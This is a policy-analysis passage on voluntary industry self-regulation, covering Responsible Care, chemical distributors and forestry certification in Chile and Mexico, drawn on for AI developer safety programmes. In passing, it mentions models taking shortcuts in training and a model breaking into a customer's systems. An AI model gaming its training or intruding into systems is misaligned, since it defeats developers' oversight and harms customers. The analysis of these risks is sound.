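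Members may also copy one another's practice because it is useful to them. A lagging developer that learns to catch its models taking shortcuts in training ends up with models that do their tasks properly, so it has its own reason to keep checking. It has much less reason to copy a rule that would stop a profitable launch.

King and Lenox cite a study of 16 plants in which Responsible Care had the most influence on firms that already had some environmental programme. In theory, a peer programme should instead help the worst firms most, since they have the most to be embarrassed about and to learn. But a coach may have nobody to teach at a developer with no testing staff.

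Critics expect firms to use such programmes opportunistically. Firms under public pressure would normally respond in different ways, which would help outsiders see which ones were serious. A common code hides those differences behind what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Membership also works as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a company can tell a court that it followed accepted practice and so was not negligent. Careless firms have the most reason to join for this protection (adverse selection), and any firm may take less care once it is covered (moral hazard).

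Membership can hide a firm's poor performance only while outsiders cannot judge the firm for themselves. King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical firms, and their results suggested that members improved more slowly.

### Leaders, laggards, loners and free riders

Lenox sorts firms by whether they join a programme and whether they do more than the law requires.

| | Stays out | Joins |
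|---|---|---|
| Makes the effort | Loner | Leader |
| Does not make the effort | Free rider | Laggard |

He uses "laggard" only for members of the programme, and counts a developer with poor safety practice that stays out as a free rider.

Leaders in the chemical industry were mostly large firms that specialised in chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont. Lenox thinks Responsible Care would probably have collapsed without them, because they were the reason the public trusted it. Laggards joined for protection and the chance to learn, and relied on the leaders' reputation. Free riders tended to be small firms, or firms that made few chemicals, and outsiders would hardly have noticed their absence from the programme. Loners had their own reasons to behave well, and some may have stayed out to avoid being associated with the laggards.

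A coaching cohort tries to turn laggards into leaders in this sense. It does nothing about free riders unless they can be persuaded to join, and it may miss an excellent coach if a careful loner stays out.

Lenox's remedy for laggards is to monitor members and expel those that do not comply. Expulsion protects the programme's reputation, but the expelled firm becomes a free rider, and an accident there could harm the industry as much as before. Threatening expulsion is therefore more useful than carrying it out, at least when the laggard might still improve. A programme could give a firm a year of coaching and a deadline to comply, and expel it only if it missed that deadline.

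### Clubs with weak and strong enforcement

Prakash and Potoski explain voluntary programmes with the economic theory of clubs. Just as a golf club gives people a reason to pay its fee by keeping non-members off the course, an environmental programme gives firms a reason to join by letting only members use its name. Members get the goodwill that customers, regulators and neighbours attach to the name, and their main obligation in return is to spend money on something that benefits the public, such as cutting pollution.

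A firm decides whether to join a programme and then whether to follow its rules. Whether it joins depends on how the value of using the programme's name compares with the cost of meeting its standards. Stricter standards make the name more valuable but put some firms off, so a milder programme can achieve more in total. For example, a strict programme with 3 members that each improve by 10 points would gain 30 points, while a milder one with 12 members that each improve by 4 points would gain 48. The strict programme may also attract only firms that were already good, which would make it doubtful that the programme caused even the 30-point gain.

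Whether the rival changes depends largely on how the club enforces its standards. Potoski and Prakash call the enforcement tools "swords", and they include outside audits, publication of results, and sanctions. If enforcement is weak, a member can benefit from the club's reputation without meeting its standards. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compares the rules of more than 400 programmes, concludes that weak monitoring lets members shirk even when the standards are strong.

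Potoski and Prakash allow that some members, especially small firms that joined because a customer insisted, break the rules because they lack the skill or information to comply, not because they are cheating. Fining these members doesn't teach them how to comply.

ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a plant's environmental effects, addresses both cheating and ignorance. It requires the plant to find and correct its own problems, which helps if managers did not know about them, and outside auditors make it harder to ignore the rules deliberately. Preparing and auditing one plant can cost from $25,000 to over $100,000. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, compared about 3,700 American plants and found that certified ones complied better with government regulations than they would have without joining. *Covenants with weak swords* classes the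 standard's enforcement as weak, but finds that certified plants still cut their emissions more than others.

So a club may not need strong enforcement to do some good, though the effect seems small. A review of *The Voluntary Environmentalists* objects that Prakash and Potoski show, at most, slightly lower self-reported emissions from plants, and that something other than certification may explain the difference. Prakash and Potoski also found that ISO 14001 appealed most to firms with middling records and less to the worst performers, which had the most room to improve.

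### When coaching works: an invented example

Suppose a lagging developer is considering a safety practice, such as an independent test of every model before release. Amounts below are in millions of dollars.

- The practice costs the developer c = 10.
- It brings the developer a benefit of b = 4, perhaps by catching faults that would have driven customers away.
- The programme's membership label is worth L = 5 in goodwill.
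- The developer can also adopt the practice on paper only, which costs nothing and still earns the label. Someone exposes the pretence with probability p, and exposure costs the developer S = 5.

The developer can expect these payoffs:

adopt in earnest: L + b − c

adopt on paper: L − pS

stay out: 0

It prefers earnest adoption to the paper kind if L + b − c is greater than L − pS, which simplifies to

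pS > c − b

A developer that joins will follow the practice only if the expected penalty for faking it exceeds the practice's net cost. The value of the label, L, doesn't affect this choice because the developer gets the label either way. A more prestigious label would therefore attract more members without making them more likely to follow the practice, unless members exposed as faking it lost the label. In that case, the penalty for exposure, S, would rise with L.

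Without coaching, the bar is 10 − 4 = 6. The expected penalty is at most 5, even if the programme catches every pretender, so checks alone can't get the developer to adopt the practice. If coaching cuts the cost of the practice to 6, the bar drops to 2. The developer still pretends if p = 0.1, because the expected penalty is 0.5, which is below the bar. If p = 0.5, the expected penalty rises to 2.5, which is above the bar, and the developer really adopts the practice.

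| Cost c | Chance of exposure p | Penalty S | Adopt in earnest | Adopt on paper | Stay out | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no coaching) | 0.1 | 5 | −1 | 4.5 | 0 | on paper |
| 10 (no coaching) | 0.5 | 5 | −1 | 2.5 | 0 | on paper |
| 6 (coaching) | 0.1 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 | on paper |
| 6 (coaching) | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | in earnest |
| 10 (no coaching) | 0.5 | 20 | −1 | −5 | 0 | stay out |
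| 6 (coaching) | 0.5 | 20 | 3 | −5 | 0 | in earnest |
| 3 (more coaching) | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 | in earnest |

A much larger penalty doesn't replace coaching. With S = 20 and p = 0.5, the expected penalty is 10, well above the threshold of 6, so the developer stops pretending. But earnest adoption would leave it 1 worse off than staying out, so it stays out. The programme's members would be honest, but the programme would have no effect on this developer. With coaching, the same penalty keeps the developer in the programme and honest.

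If coaching brings c below b, as in the last row, the developer gains from the practice and would adopt it without a sanction or even the label, as long as someone showed it how. The developer doesn't count the public's benefit from the test, however large, so coaching alone should work best for practices that save the firm money or trouble, and worst for those that mainly protect other people.

### What the example leaves out

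Coaching may change p and b as well as the cost. A coach who works through a developer's tests with its staff will notice if the tests don't exist, which raises p. But a coach may also teach the developer what auditors look for, which makes pretending easier. And if coaches report what they see, the developer has a reason to hide its worst problems from the people who could help fix them. It may be better for someone else to do the checking, such as the outside auditors that the White House accord requires. Coaching might also raise b by convincing managers that a risk they had dismissed could ruin the firm.

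How much a safety practice sets a developer back depends on what its competitors do. A test that delays a launch by a month hurts a firm if rivals launch in the meantime, but much less if they run the same test. Several developers might each refuse to test alone but be willing to if the others did. Coaching a whole group at once could help, provided each firm can see that the others are testing.

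The value of the label can change too. One exposed pretender may make customers doubt every member, hurting the honest firms as well. Potoski and Prakash also point out that outsiders may punish firms for staying out without rewarding them for joining. If the developer lost 5 by staying out and gained nothing from the label, the pressure to join and the temptation to pretend would both be the same as before.

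Real firms can also adopt only part of a practice. A developer might run the test properly and then launch the model regardless of the result, which would satisfy an auditor who checked only that the test took place.

The example also assumes that the leader will agree to coach. A leader that expects weak checks can predict that the laggard will probably take the label and ignore the lessons, so it may decide not to send its engineers.

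## Did the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme improve its members?

Responsible Care, the safety and environmental programme of America's chemical makers, probably did not get its members to cut pollution faster than other chemical firms. It may have prevented some accidents at their plants, though the estimates are shaky. For about fifteen years the programme relied on self-assessment and encouragement. The industry then made outside audits compulsory, which allowed researchers to check whether members did better afterwards.

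### How the programme worked

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox cite polls in which the share of people with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output. They ratified Responsible Care in October 1989, and from then on a company had to adopt it to stay in the association.

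The programme's six codes listed over 100 management practices, covering pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, emergency planning with neighbours, and the handling of products after sale. The codes required inputs, such as procedures and specialised staff, and left each company to choose its own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not set an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

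Every year each company assessed its own progress and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive. The association held workshops and thousands of meetings, where leading firms could find lagging ones, and it later began contacting slow members to offer help. Its stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it never did so.

Campaigners tested members' promise to tell the public about their safety and environmental policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that the Public Interest Research Group phoned 192 member plants in 1992 with nine questions. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered all nine. When the group tried again in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

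### Slow tightening

The association added pressure in stages, most of which Nash describes in *Industry Codes of Practice*:

- In the mid-1990s it introduced optional verification visits.
- In 1996 it began giving the names of lagging firms to a committee of its board, and set the end of 1999 as the deadline for adopting every practice.
- In 1998 it told each firm to set at least one performance goal and report publicly on it.
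- In June 2000 its board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and show the ranking to the membership.
- In 2005 it made certification by outside auditors compulsory.

The association relied on chief executives being embarrassed in front of their peers, but for the first six years, until 1996, only a consultant hired to add up the results knew how each member was doing. Once board members and staff started pressing the lagging members, some firms reportedly left the association.

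The verification visits came close to peer review. A consultant assembled a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team interviewed staff, walked round the plant and talked to neighbours, suppliers and distributors. But it checked only that the company had a system, such as a written plan for responding to a transport accident, not whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who saw it. By July 2000, about half the members had received a visit.

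### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox could measure pollution from both members and non-members because American plants above a certain size have had to report toxic emissions to the government since 1987. They followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were in the programme in 1990, but members owned about a third of the plants.

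The two researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

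Members tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals. They were also dirtier than similar firms, as adverse selection would produce. But the association imposed the programme on its existing members, so the pattern in 1990 partly reflects who already belonged. Firms that joined later were somewhat dirtier than those that stayed out, but so were the firms that left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully.

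The figures below show how much more members' scores improved per year than non-members', from 1990 to 1996. Negative numbers mean members improved more slowly. Standard errors are in brackets, and researchers normally rule out chance only when an estimate is at least about twice its standard error.

| | Without fixed effects | With fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | −0.045 (0.014) | −0.070 (0.040) |
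| Plants | −0.021 (0.008) | −0.009 (0.021) |

In the left-hand column, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. In the right-hand column, which adds firm fixed effects, the difference is no longer significant, partly because each firm's constant absorbs any effect of membership if the firm belonged throughout the period. The right-hand estimate therefore depends on the few firms that joined or left, and can't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

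They also used a difference-in-differences estimate to compare the association's members with other firms before and after the programme began. Here membership made a significant difference even with fixed effects. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 12 percentage points for other firms but only about 1 for members. The gap is narrower when plants are compared instead of firms, with a rise of 19 points for non-members' plants and 11 for members'.

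This is weaker evidence of failure than it may seem, because Responsible Care may have affected non-members too. Members had to check the environmental practices of their suppliers and customers, some of which were chemical firms outside the programme. The programme may also have drawn campaigners' and regulators' attention to firms that stayed out. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and comparing members with non-members can't show how much emissions would have fallen without Responsible Care.

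The average also hides differences among members. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said that many members were doing almost nothing and that this cancelled out the efforts of companies like DuPont.

### A second look at pollution

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought that King and Lenox's results left the question open for two reasons. First, the firms that joined may have been those that found pollution hardest to cut, so a simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was. Second, King and Lenox had partly reconstructed plant size from the change in output that each plant reports, and plants report this figure inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

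To deal with the first problem, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables drawn mainly from a firm's other plants. If Dow Chemical is under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join Responsible Care, which then also applies to its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana. This assumption would fail if Dow's engineers developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana.

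A working paper covering 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001 found that membership in Responsible Care did not reduce pollution per employee on average. A small group of plants improved because of the programme, but a much larger group got worse. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7–9%.

The version published in 2013 has a larger sample, of 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms, and a larger estimate. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% and its pollution intensity by 15.1%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the 15.9% increase offset nearly four years of reductions.

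The direction of this result is more believable than its size, which changed a lot between versions. The raw trends also point the opposite way, since a footnote in the working paper reports that air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% at other plants. A few very dirty plants can dominate an average like this, and members may have had more easy improvements available. Still, the conclusion that the programme did harm depends on the statistical adjustments, so anyone who doubts the instruments has reason to doubt the harm. Neither research team found a general benefit for members.

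### Did it prevent accidents?

The best evidence for Responsible Care is about accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants per year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members' plants were also larger and dirtier, so this comparison doesn't show how many accidents they would have had without the programme. To estimate that, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again used an instrumental variable, the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consists of "hazardous air pollutants", a legal category. The law already makes firms cut these pollutants, so a firm that emits mostly these has to do little more to meet the programme's pollution code and is more likely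 to join. The equipment used to cut them, such as an incinerator on a chimney, does little to stop a worker falling or a tank bursting, so the share should affect accidents mainly through membership.

By this method, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants per year, a reduction of 69%. For accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of safety rules related to the programme's codes, the reduction was 86%. These effects are very large for a programme without penalties, and there are several reasons to treat them with caution.

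The estimates pass only a lenient test of statistical significance, which allows a one-in-ten chance of a false positive. They also imply that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 a year without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. For process and code-related accidents alone, the implied rate is 6.70 per 100 plants, which is higher than the rate for all accidents combined. That is impossible, so at least one of these figures must be badly wrong.

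Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried a simpler method, matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme. They estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants per year, or roughly 30%. That seems more plausible, though matching can't account for unrecorded differences between plants. The researchers found no significant effect on fatal accidents, and neither the 69% nor the 86% figure is about deaths alone.

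Li and colleagues applied a similar method to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest the programme may have helped only in its early years, or that other firms had caught up. In their data, the share of hazardous air pollutants did not significantly predict which firms joined. This casts some doubt on the earlier method too.

A programme like this could plausibly do more about accidents than about pollution, though. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that accidents are expensive for the company, through damage, liability and insurance. A plant can often prevent them cheaply if its managers pay attention, and its workers have good reason to cooperate. Cutting pollution often means buying equipment or redesigning a process, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

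To get managers' attention, the programme required chief executives to sign the annual reports and plants to audit their own safety, and executives from leading firms pressed their counterparts at quarterly regional meetings. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to a chemical accident may be a model that breaks into a customer's systems. That would harm the developer as well as the customer, so a peer programme might help prevent it.

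### What 16 companies told interviewers

Emissions and accident records can't show what happened inside the firms. *Industry codes as agents of change* (Howard, Nash and Ehrenfeld, 1999) looked at how 16 medium-sized companies put the programme into practice. Nash's later account of the interviews sorts the companies into four groups.

"Drifters" said the programme had little effect beyond making them write down what they already did. "Promoters" used it mainly to advertise a good environmental reputation. "Adopters" found it a valuable tool and involved product managers, designers and marketing staff as well as environmental specialists. "Leaders" thought their practices were already strong, but put a lot of money and senior managers' time into going further. One called the programme a "whole new way of thinking".

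So firms with the same obligations responded very differently, and how much a firm changed seems to have depended largely on how committed its managers already were. This may help explain why studies of the average member found so little improvement.

However, nearly all the firms changed in two areas. Their employees became more involved with the people living near their plants, which many interviewees saw as the whole point of the programme. All 16 also demanded more of the firms that transported and distributed their chemicals. Every company had set up a system to audit its carriers' safety. Many inspected their distributors' sites, several offered them training, and a few stopped using distributors that fell short.

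These changes wouldn't necessarily appear in data on a plant's emissions. Nash notes that King and Lenox did not try to measure community relations or the oversight of distributors, where the programme seems to have had the most effect. But the interviewers relied on what companies said about themselves and did not compare them with non-members. Chemical firms everywhere were under pressure after Bhopal, and some might have started talking to their neighbours without the programme.

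### Compulsory audits

King and Lenox ended their 2000 study by suggesting that such a programme may need "informed outsiders" who can check members and impose sanctions. The industry took some of that advice. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that after some resistance, the industry changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system to discipline and help firms that did not comply. He thought early results were encouraging, including signs that members were more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste.

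The association announced the change in 2002 and launched certification in 2005. Accredited auditors visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants. All members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. The American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry* says members must still undergo such audits.

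*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' and non-members' plants before and after the programme introduced certification, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how serious they were.

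These results cast doubt on the view that outside audits fix a weak peer programme. Audits may have failed to make a difference for several reasons, each with different implications.

The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, explains that certification requires a company to have a system for setting, pursuing and reviewing its environmental goals, but not to meet a set pollution level. A plant with a good system and modest goals could therefore pass without getting cleaner. The audits required by the White House accord have the same weakness.

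The programme may also have added little because the law came to require much of the same work. In 1988, government rules covered only 13% of the activities that Responsible Care asked for, but by 2002 they covered 75%. Coglianese and Nash (2006) note that the programme had much in common with a section of the Clean Air Act that requires plants to prepare for chemical accidents. An audit may not change much if it confirms that a company is doing what the law already requires. AI developers face far fewer legal requirements of this kind, so auditing them could achieve more.

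Li and colleagues suggest another explanation for the accident result. Preventing accidents is in a firm's own interest, so members may already have been doing what the programme required before any audit.

Finally, the studies could have missed a real effect. Serious accidents are rare, so even a sizeable improvement would be hard to tell from luck. Li and colleagues' 2014 draft, which used a larger set of plants, included only 150 accidents over 16 years, 55 of them at members' plants. The association also refused to tell the researchers which firms belonged, so they had to assume that any firm on the lists for both 2001 and 2005 had been a member in between. In the draft of the emissions study, members' emissions fell faster than other plants' in 2009 and 2010, which may mean that certification takes several years to work. But the recession that ended in mid-2009, and the recovery after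 it, may have affected the two groups differently.

Earlier research on ISO 14001, the environmental standard that the association used as the model for its certification, did find that certified plants cut their emissions more than others. One possible reason for the difference is that those plants had volunteered for an audit, whereas Responsible Care members needed one to stay in their trade association. Managers who choose to be audited may be more willing to act on the findings.

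Audits can still discourage false claims even if emissions stay the same. The two studies also did not test audits of actual results or audits backed by expelling firms that fail. But AI companies should not expect outside audits alone to make lagging firms safer.

### Chemical distributors and their suppliers

Chemical distributors, which store and deliver manufacturers' chemicals, used much tougher enforcement. Their trade association started the Responsible Distribution Process in 1991, largely because of Responsible Care. Manufacturers in Responsible Care had to check their distributors' practices, and their contracts let them audit distributors' sites. A distributor with a dozen suppliers might face a dozen different audits, and many distributors wanted a single audit that every supplier would accept.

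The distributors' association was willing to lose members. It suspended several companies that missed the first deadline for self-assessment in 1992, though all of them later complied and rejoined. From 1994 members had to send their environmental policies to an outside firm for checking, and in 1995 the association expelled three that refused. In 1998 it voted to require on-site audits by another outside firm, and it expelled nine companies that refused them. By April 2000 the auditors had made more than 120 visits and found three companies whose systems were poor enough to need a second audit. Such companies had a year to fix the problems and had to pay for the second audit.

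Nash describes the association expelling companies for refusing to be checked, not for being found unsafe. It also kept their names secret, which spared them most of the public embarrassment. Even so, it went much further than the manufacturers' association, which had expelled nobody.

The difference was that a distributor with a poor safety record could lose its suppliers and have nothing to sell, while a manufacturer that left Responsible Care lost its place in a trade association. The ordinary audit showed only that a distributor had, for example, a written procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals from a truck. Some manufacturers wanted more assurance, and a group that included Dow, Shell and ExxonMobil negotiated an additional inspection, in which an inspector would report how workers actually unloaded the trucks. Eighteen manufacturers paid for these inspections and could read the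 report before deciding whether to do business with the distributor.

Nash calls this "lead industry regulation". Large companies with a lot of reputation at stake set standards for the firms they trade with, and enforce them by threatening to take their business elsewhere. A large company can usually find another distributor, whereas a trade association depends on its members for money and can't easily drive them away.

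In her other example, Ford and General Motors announced in September 1999 that their main suppliers would have to obtain ISO 14001 certificates. The chemical makers' association tried to persuade them that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford was not convinced and wanted an independent auditor. The chemical makers then faced the kind of pressure they had put on their distributors.

Leading AI developers can't put the same pressure on a lagging rival unless they also do business with it. Some, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, sell computing power to other developers and could make safety checks a condition of the contract. Large customers could do the same when they buy access to a model. But if a company cut off a competitor on safety grounds, people would suspect it of trying to get rid of the competition, and the competitor might sue. The chemical manufacturers had less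 of this problem because they mostly dealt with distributors, not rivals.

Nash hypothesised that codes work best when large companies enforce them on their trading partners. She showed that the distributors' association had stricter rules and used them, but she had no data on whether its members had fewer spills or accidents as a result. She also warned that large companies might repeat the faults of government regulation, such as rigidity and inefficiency. To test the idea, she proposed comparing distributors that handle Responsible Care members' products with distributors that don't. Researchers would have to allow for selection, because careful manufacturers probably choose distributors that are already careful.

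## Did forestry schemes do better under industry control or outside control?

Forestry schemes seem to have protected forests better when environmental groups helped write the rules than when the timber industry wrote them alone. The best evidence comes from Chile, where landowners joined rival schemes at about the same time. Elsewhere, schemes under outside control have sometimes made no measurable difference, partly because they certified forests whose owners already managed them well.

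### Two rival schemes

In the late 1980s, European consumers boycotted tropical timber to slow deforestation. Sample (2000), in *Forest management certification*, points out that the boycott hurt careful producers as much as careless ones. Certification is meant to help buyers tell the two apart. An inspector checks how a company manages its forest, and a company that passes can put a label on its wood.

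In 1993 the World Wide Fund for Nature brought environmental groups and forest companies together to found the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). Its board has three chambers, for environmental, economic and social interests, so that each can keep the others in check. The FSC writes the standards but leaves inspection to outside certifiers. As Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015) explain in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, certifiers inspect a forest before granting a five-year certificate, then every year. An owner who doesn't fix problems promptly can lose the certificate.

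The American Forest & Paper Association, the US industry's trade association, started the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994. Its polling had shown that about 55% of people thought the industry did not practise sustainable forestry. According to Sample, the survey's conclusion was that the industry "doesn't have a communications problem, it has a behavior problem". The industry also had reason to fear regulation. When the government listed the northern spotted owl as a threatened species in 1990, logging ended on about 9 million acres of the Pacific Northwest, according to Nash.

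*Making the Brand* (Archambault, 2006) describes the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) as the industry's answer to the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). American companies thought the FSC's standards unrealistic because they required wood to be tracked at every step from the forest to the shop, and American mills buy from many small landowners. The SFI's rules were more procedural and covered only forest management, while the FSC's also covered the rights of workers and indigenous people. Every member of the trade association had to adopt the SFI's principles, but at first each company vouched for its own compliance.

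### How competition changed the industry's rules

The SFI gradually became more like its rival:

- By early 2000 the association had turned its principles into a formal standard, allowed non-members to take part under licence, and given companies the option of an outside audit.
- In 2000 it announced that a "multi-stakeholder" board would manage the programme, according to a document listed by Cashore, Auld and Newsom (2003) in *The United States' Race to Certify Sustainable Forestry*.
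- By 2006 the SFI, like the FSC, was accrediting independent certifiers.

Competition probably contributed to this. In 1999 Home Depot, the home-improvement chain, began giving preference to FSC wood after a long campaign by environmental groups. Archambault reports that the policy had almost no effect on how many American timber companies sought FSC certificates, but it may have given them a reason to make their own scheme more credible. Competition was not the only cause, since Sample credits the earliest changes to a panel of outside experts that the association had appointed to advise it.

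The changes had limits. When Sample wrote, the panel could only advise, and the association's own board decided what went into the standard. He compared this unfavourably with accounting, where an independent body sets the rules that auditors apply. By early 2002, only a minority of the association's members had completed an outside audit or committed to one.

Competition also gave companies an easier option. Many people in the industry thought the FSC had given in to hard-line environmental groups and was setting standards that few companies could meet at a profit. Sample saw a choice between a standard that raises ordinary practice across many forests and a "gold standard" for a few exemplary ones, and he thought no organisation could pursue both. American companies mostly chose the SFI. In 2002 about 12 million acres in North America had FSC certificates, while the trade association was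 claiming 150 million acres enrolled in the SFI by 2006. (Enrolling land is a weaker test than passing an FSC inspection, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

Cashore, Vertinsky and colleagues (2005), in *Private or Self-Regulation?*, surveyed firms in Canada, the United States and Germany about their choice of forest certification scheme. Firms that preferred the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) did so because they thought it was better for the environment, while firms that chose another scheme had economic reasons. The more a company knew about its options, the less likely it was to pursue FSC certification.

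AI developers may soon have a similar choice. If the planned Standards Authority sets demanding rules, a lagging developer could look for a body with easier ones, such as an alliance that writes its own guidelines. Competition between the two bodies would raise standards only if customers or governments cared which certificate a developer held.

### Expulsion and the quality of entrants

A scheme's rules can also affect which firms join it. Nash compared how four American trade associations checked and punished their members around 2000:

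| Programme | Who checked members | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative | the company itself, with optional outside audits | expulsion |
| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | outside auditors, compulsory | expulsion |
| Responsible Care (chemical makers) | the company itself, with optional visits by a team of industry managers and outsiders | telling other members about poor performance |
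| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textile makers) | the company itself | little beyond peer pressure |

In *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection* (2003), Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes to see whether such programmes attract poor performers. Lenox draws on that comparison and his studies of Responsible Care to argue that a programme with no explicit penalties is likely to suffer from adverse selection. A firm that wants only the label has less reason to join if it might be expelled, so the threat may improve a programme's membership before the programme expels anyone.

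The argument is sensible, but four programmes are too few to separate the effect of expulsion from other differences between industries. As with Responsible Care, the forestry association imposed its programme on existing members. The textile code was optional and had the weakest sanctions, yet Nash does not describe it as a refuge for bad firms. About a third of the textile association's members took part, and they tended to supply brands such as Levi's and The Gap, which had their own codes of conduct. These demanding customers may have done some of the screening that the association did not.

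### Chile

A scheme can attract firms that already perform well without improving them. In *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, Heilmayr and Lambin (2016) measured improvement under three schemes. By the end of the twentieth century, the main cause of deforestation in Chile was timber companies replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. All three schemes banned this and called for third-party monitoring, but they differed in who had written the rules.

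Heilmayr and Lambin used land-use maps to work out how fast companies converted natural forest to plantation on each property in 1986–2001 and 2001–2011. They matched properties in a scheme with similar properties outside it, on features such as distance to markets and how profitable a plantation would be, and then used difference-in-differences. Across all properties, companies converted an average of 2.35% of natural forest each year in the first period.

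| Scheme | Who wrote the rules | Effect on the yearly conversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| FSC | companies and environmental groups together | down 0.87 percentage points (± 0.37) |
| Joint Solutions Project | companies and campaigners, after a hostile campaign | down 0.51 percentage points (± 0.30) |
| CERTFOR | the industry's trade association with government-linked agencies | no significant reduction |

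The FSC also did significantly better than CERTFOR in a direct comparison. Both schemes had outside monitors, so auditing alone cannot explain the gap. This fits the finding that compulsory audits made no detectable difference to Responsible Care. It also matters for the White House accord, which requires AI companies to hire outside auditors but largely leaves the companies to write the standards.

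However, the companies that chose the FSC had been converting less forest before they joined, and they were willing to work with environmental groups. The FSC also restricted certificates for plantations that had replaced natural forest, which kept out some of the worst offenders. Matching and difference-in-differences adjust for some of these differences, but a company that was already planning to stop clearing forest might have picked the FSC for that reason. Heilmayr and Lambin do not claim that collaboration caused the better results, because they had only three schemes to compare.

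"Outside control" also slightly misdescribes the FSC's role in Chile, because nearly all the companies it certified there in its first five years had helped write the Chilean standard. Environmental groups had strong influence too, whereas CERTFOR's founders had left such groups out.

The Joint Solutions Project is the most relevant of the three to lagging firms, because campaigners chose its members for their bad records. In 2002 the group ForestEthics ran an advertisement in the New York Times urging Americans to buy only FSC-certified Chilean timber. Home Depot then helped convene meetings between environmental groups and Chile's two largest forestry companies, Arauco and CMPC. In 2003 the companies promised to stop clearing natural forest on their land. Conversion of natural forest then fell, which suggests that lagging firms can change under pressure from a customer and a public campaign,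 without coaching.

Competition affected CERTFOR, the industry's scheme in Chile, too. Early outside reviews criticised it for protecting natural forest poorly, but its final rules clearly limited the conversion of natural forest, and Heilmayr and Lambin think the FSC's existence may have made them stricter. Arauco and CMPC had backed CERTFOR as an alternative to the FSC. When campaigners kept criticising it, both companies sought FSC certificates as well.

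Properties in two or three schemes generally did no better than properties in one, and sometimes did worse. Companies converted about 124,000 hectares of natural forest on these properties between 1986 and 2011. Heilmayr and Lambin estimate that the three schemes together saved only 3,820 hectares. The second period began before most companies had joined, so this estimate probably understates how well they kept their promises after joining.

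Large companies seem to have changed the most. For *The impacts of forest certification for Chilean forestry businesses*, Tricallotis, Gunningham and Kanowski interviewed 72 people in and around the industry and found that certification had the greatest effect on plantations and on larger businesses. *Pine plantations and five decades of land use change in central Chile* criticises certification as useful only for big companies that export.

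### Mexico, Indonesia and elsewhere

FSC certification had no detectable effect on deforestation in Mexico. Blackman and colleagues studied 64 certified forests, most of them owned by communities, between 2001 and 2012. They used matching and fixed effects to compare these with similar uncertified forests in the same regions, drawn from a pool of 2,946. Their 2018 journal article reports the same result.

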